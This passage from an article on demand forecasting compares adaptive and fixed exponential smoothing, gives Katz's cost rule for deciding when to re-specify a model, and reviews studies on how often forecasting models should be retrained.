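The drawback is clearer with a one-off order. Suppose demand is 130 in week 21 and exactly 100 in every week after that. With a fixed constant, the forecast rises to 106 and then falls to 104.8, 103.8 and 103.1. With Trigg and Leach's rule, it rises to 114.2 and then falls to 112.0, 111.2 and 108.6. The recovery is slow because the smoothed error passes through zero as it changes from positive to negative, which cuts the constant to 0.06 in week 23, when the forecast is still 12 units too high. Over the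 four weeks, the adaptive method over-forecasts by 46 units and the fixed one by 18.

Quiet periods are a problem too. Even when nothing has changed, the signal has a standard deviation of about 0.3 at these settings, so the smoothing constant would exceed 0.3 in roughly a third of weeks.

*A Design of Adaptive Exponential Smoothing Using a Change Detection Statistic* (Jun, 1992) compared Trigg and Leach's method with fixed smoothing on a standard test series, with between one and nine random level changes added to its last 40 values. Fixed smoothing had the larger mean squared error in every setting, by about 2% with one small change and about 55% with nine large ones, going by Jun's ratios. However, few products change level nine times in 40 periods. Jun also did not test a series without changes, where the fixed constant should do best. Jun's own method, which sets the constant from a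 statistic designed to detect level changes, had smaller errors than Trigg and Leach's when changes were large and frequent, but larger errors when there was only one.

Evidence from real data is weaker. Gardner concluded in 1985 that there was no credible evidence for any form of adaptive smoothing. By his 2006 review, he had found one method that clearly improved on a fixed constant, which James Taylor published in 2004. Taylor's constant is

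a = 1 / (1 + exp(A + B × e²))

where e is the latest error and the forecaster estimates A and B from the product's own history. If large errors have usually marked real shifts, the estimate of B will be negative and the next large error will raise the constant. If they have usually been outliers, B will be positive and a large error will lower it. Trigg and Leach's rule has no way to learn that difference. In Taylor's test on 1,428 monthly series, with 25,704 one-step forecasts, the method was the most accurate of those compared.

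Other results Gardner reports are mixed. One rule for seasonal forecasts sets the smoothing constant equal to the latest percentage error. It gave the best published results on data from the first M competition, but the worst of the smoothing methods on data from the third. A 1993 study of 967 products at an electronics distributor measured the cost of excess stock and lost margin instead of accuracy. For products with margins above 10%, a fixed constant was cheaper than an adaptive one.

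Automatic reactions can also compound their own mistakes. Han and Qu's system kept speeding up its learning after false alarms until the forecasts became useless. It is safer to keep the constant fixed and use the alarm to alert a person, at least for products where a wrong reaction is expensive.

### Whether changing the model is worth the cost

Resetting a level takes a minute. Re-specifying a model can take days, and the new model may be no better. Harrison Katz of Airbnb (not the Joseph Katz who wrote about control charts) gives a rule for this decision. Re-specify if

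q × K × c_B > c_R

where q is the probability that the model's form is wrong enough to matter, K is the number of future periods affected, c_B is the avoidable loss in each of those periods and c_R is the cost of making the change. That last cost includes computing, staff time, checking, and any disruption from forecasts that suddenly move.

Suppose the planner suspects that demand for the example product has started to climb by one unit a week, which leaves the smoothed forecast five units too low. Each unit of error costs $6 a week in lost sales and urgent deliveries, so the avoidable loss is $30 a week. The company will replace the product in 26 weeks, and building and checking a model with a trend would cost $300. If the trend is real, the new model saves 26 × $30 = $780, so the change breaks even when the probability of a trend is 300/780, or 38%. At a probability of 25%, the expected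 saving is $195 and the planner should keep the current model. If further errors raise the probability to 60%, the expected saving is $468 and the change is worth making. For a cheap washer that loses $0.30 a week, the change could save at most $7.80, so it would not be worth $300 even if the trend were certain.

Katz defines the avoidable loss as the loss the replacement would remove. If the new model would remove only three of the five units of bias, the saving is $18 a week and the break-even probability rises to 64%.

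Estimating q is the hard part. Katz tried a measure based on how strongly the model's fit to past data supported the current form over the alternatives. In simulations with changing patterns, that measure had an average correlation of only 0.03 with later forecast errors. Comparing the current form with the alternatives on data held back from fitting gave a correlation of 0.34. Part of that correlation came from forms that were bad from the start, since it was just as high in one simulation where the pattern didn't change.

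### Testing the rule on 47,982 series

Katz tested several methods of deciding when to choose a new model form on 47,982 monthly series from the M4 competition. Each method forecast three months ahead at 36 successive dates, using the latest 36 months of data, and chose among up to 12 forms of exponential smoothing with different trends and seasonal patterns. All re-estimated their parameters every month, so they differed only in when they searched for a new form and how they picked it.

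| When the system searched for a new form | Error, relative to searching every month | Computing time | Searches per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 1.0000 | 1.00 | 36 |
| Every 4 months | 1.0000 | 0.28 | 9 |
| Every 8 months | 1.0006 | 0.17 | 5 |
| When Trigg's signal passed 0.6, or after 8 months | 0.9998 | 0.27 | 9 |
| When a rival did much better on held-back data, or after 8 months | 1.0022 | 0.28 | 5 |
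| Once, at the start | 1.0087 | 0.06 | 1 |

Searching every eight months lost 0.06% of accuracy and took a sixth of the computing time. Even a system that never searched again lost less than 1%.

Trigg's signal was as accurate as the monthly search, but it triggered nine searches per series, and a fixed schedule of nine searches was just as accurate at every forecast length from 3 to 18 months. Katz concludes that the signal in effect acted as a fixed schedule. Its start-up fault explains much of this, so the result is weak evidence about a signal with better starting values and limits. Katz also took the limits from a coarse grid instead of setting them for a chosen false alarm rate.

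For the trigger in the fifth row, the system split the 36 months into 24 for fitting and 12 for comparison. Every six months it checked whether a rival form did much better on those 12, and in this version it then adopted the winner. This did slightly worse than the eight-month schedule at three months ahead but better at longer horizons, with an error about 0.4% lower at 18 months.

A second version used the same trigger but chose the new form by AICc, a criterion that rewards fit to all 36 months and penalises extra parameters. This more cautious version beat the eight-month schedule at all five forecast lengths, though the gain was small (0.14% at 18 months). It needed about 1.7 times the computing time, because checking the rivals takes as long as searching. But it made no more searches than the schedule, which matters to a company where every change of model needs someone's approval.

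### Lasting shifts and outliers

Katz's average results don't show how much the right response depends on the cause. In a separate experiment, Katz simulated 600 monthly series with each type of known disturbance. After a permanent jump of 30% or 80%, the best policy was to search for a new form every month. Waiting for any trigger did worse because it prolonged the errors.

Outliers reversed the ranking. When 3% of months had extreme values, a trigger that rarely acted had errors 10.7% lower than those of the monthly search. When 10% did, the best trigger's errors were 8.2% lower. During a six-month burst of unusual demand, the best policy was never to search for a new form. A search over contaminated data tends to pick a bad form, and the next search may pick another.

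The triggers did well with outliers because they mostly did not go off, so the results are weak evidence that they can identify outliers. The results do support diagnosing an alarm before acting on it, because the reaction that works best after a jump in demand is among the worst after a single unusual month.

In another experiment, the eight-month search beat the trigger when the series switched between two patterns on a regular schedule, but the trigger did better as the switches became irregular. Scheduled searches may be enough for demand that changes with the school year, while alarms are more useful for demand that changes when competitors open or close.

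### Why these gains may be too small

Exponential smoothing on monthly data is one of the settings where an alarm helps least. The method corrects its own level, and in Katz's test the parameters were also re-estimated every month, so an alarm could improve only the choice of trend and seasonality. An alarm can help more with a model that doesn't correct itself, such as one with a fixed mean.

Averaging also makes the gains look smaller. Suppose one series in 50 breaks and switching models promptly cuts its error by a fifth. The average error across all 50 falls by only 0.4%, about as much as the largest gain in Katz's test, but the company selling the affected product would notice the improvement. Accuracy figures also leave out the value of the urgent orders and cancellations that an alarm can prompt.

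Monthly data also limit the trigger. It was checked twice a year using 12 months of comparisons, so a jump could go unexamined for up to six months. A product with daily sales would produce 12 observations in about two weeks.

### Updating by schedule or by test

Katz's experiment builds on *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models* (Spiliotis and Petropoulos, 2024), which compared policies on monthly and daily series, from a complete update at every review to no update at all. Re-estimating some of the parameters without searching for a new model form gave similar or better accuracy with much less computation. Spiliotis and Petropoulos also point out that unnecessary updates make forecasts less stable. A factory whose forecast for March changes every week has to keep changing its production plan, even if the forecasts are all equally accurate.

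Results for a London delivery platform were very different, probably because its demand was much less stable. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Forecasts for Platform Data Streams*, Rombouts and Wilms (2024) forecast quarter-hourly deliveries in 32 areas of the city from August 2019 to March 2021, which included the lockdowns. Each evening the system forecast the whole next day. When that day was over, a standard t-test compared the day's average squared error with the average for the earlier days since the last retraining. If the difference was significant at the 5% level, the system retrained the model for that area on the latest 180 days and started a new comparison period. Otherwise it added the day to the existing comparison period.

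The table gives the results for a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The error is the gap between forecast and actual demand as a percentage of their sum.

| When the system retrained | Average error |
|---|---|
| Every day | 23.0% |
| After the daily test detected a change | 25.0% |
| After a standard changepoint method detected a change | 27.1% |
| Every six months | 30.5% |
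| No model, same time last week | 28.3% |

The model that went six months without retraining was less accurate than repeating last week's demand. Retraining when the test triggered it recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost by not retraining daily, with an average of 123 retrainings per area in 582 days. At the 1% level, the test triggered 72 retrainings and the error rose only to 25.3%.

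Katz's finding about searches suggests a weakness in this comparison. One retraining every five days is already frequent, and the study did not include a fixed five-day schedule. Rombouts and Wilms attribute the advantage over the changepoint method to more frequent retraining, so here too the test may have helped mainly by prompting regular retraining. The test is also two-sided, so it retrains a model even when its errors have become unusually small. For a platform with hundreds of areas, the test spreads out the computing load better than a common schedule does, because areas rarely need retraining on the same day.

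Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, studied the opposite conditions, with stable retail demand and global models that each learn from thousands of products at once. Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75%. Zanotti estimates that daily-sales forecasts for a retailer the size of Walmart cost about $750,000 with weekly retraining and $250,000 with none. The loss of accuracy was under 5% for nearly all the point forecasts and at most about 6% for the probabilistic ones. Point forecasts were best with retraining every three to four weeks on the daily data and every eight to ten weeks on the weekly data. Probabilistic forecasts were best with more frequent retraining, about every two weeks on the daily data and every four on the weekly data, so a buyer who depends on the upper limit of a prediction interval has more reason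 to retrain often.

Zanotti suggests retraining only when errors pass a threshold, but did not test this. With a global model, an alarm on one product is a poor reason to retrain, because one product among 28,000 barely affects what the model learns. The planner can instead add the average recent error to that product's forecast, and retrain only in weeks when many products have alarms and the records behind them are sound.
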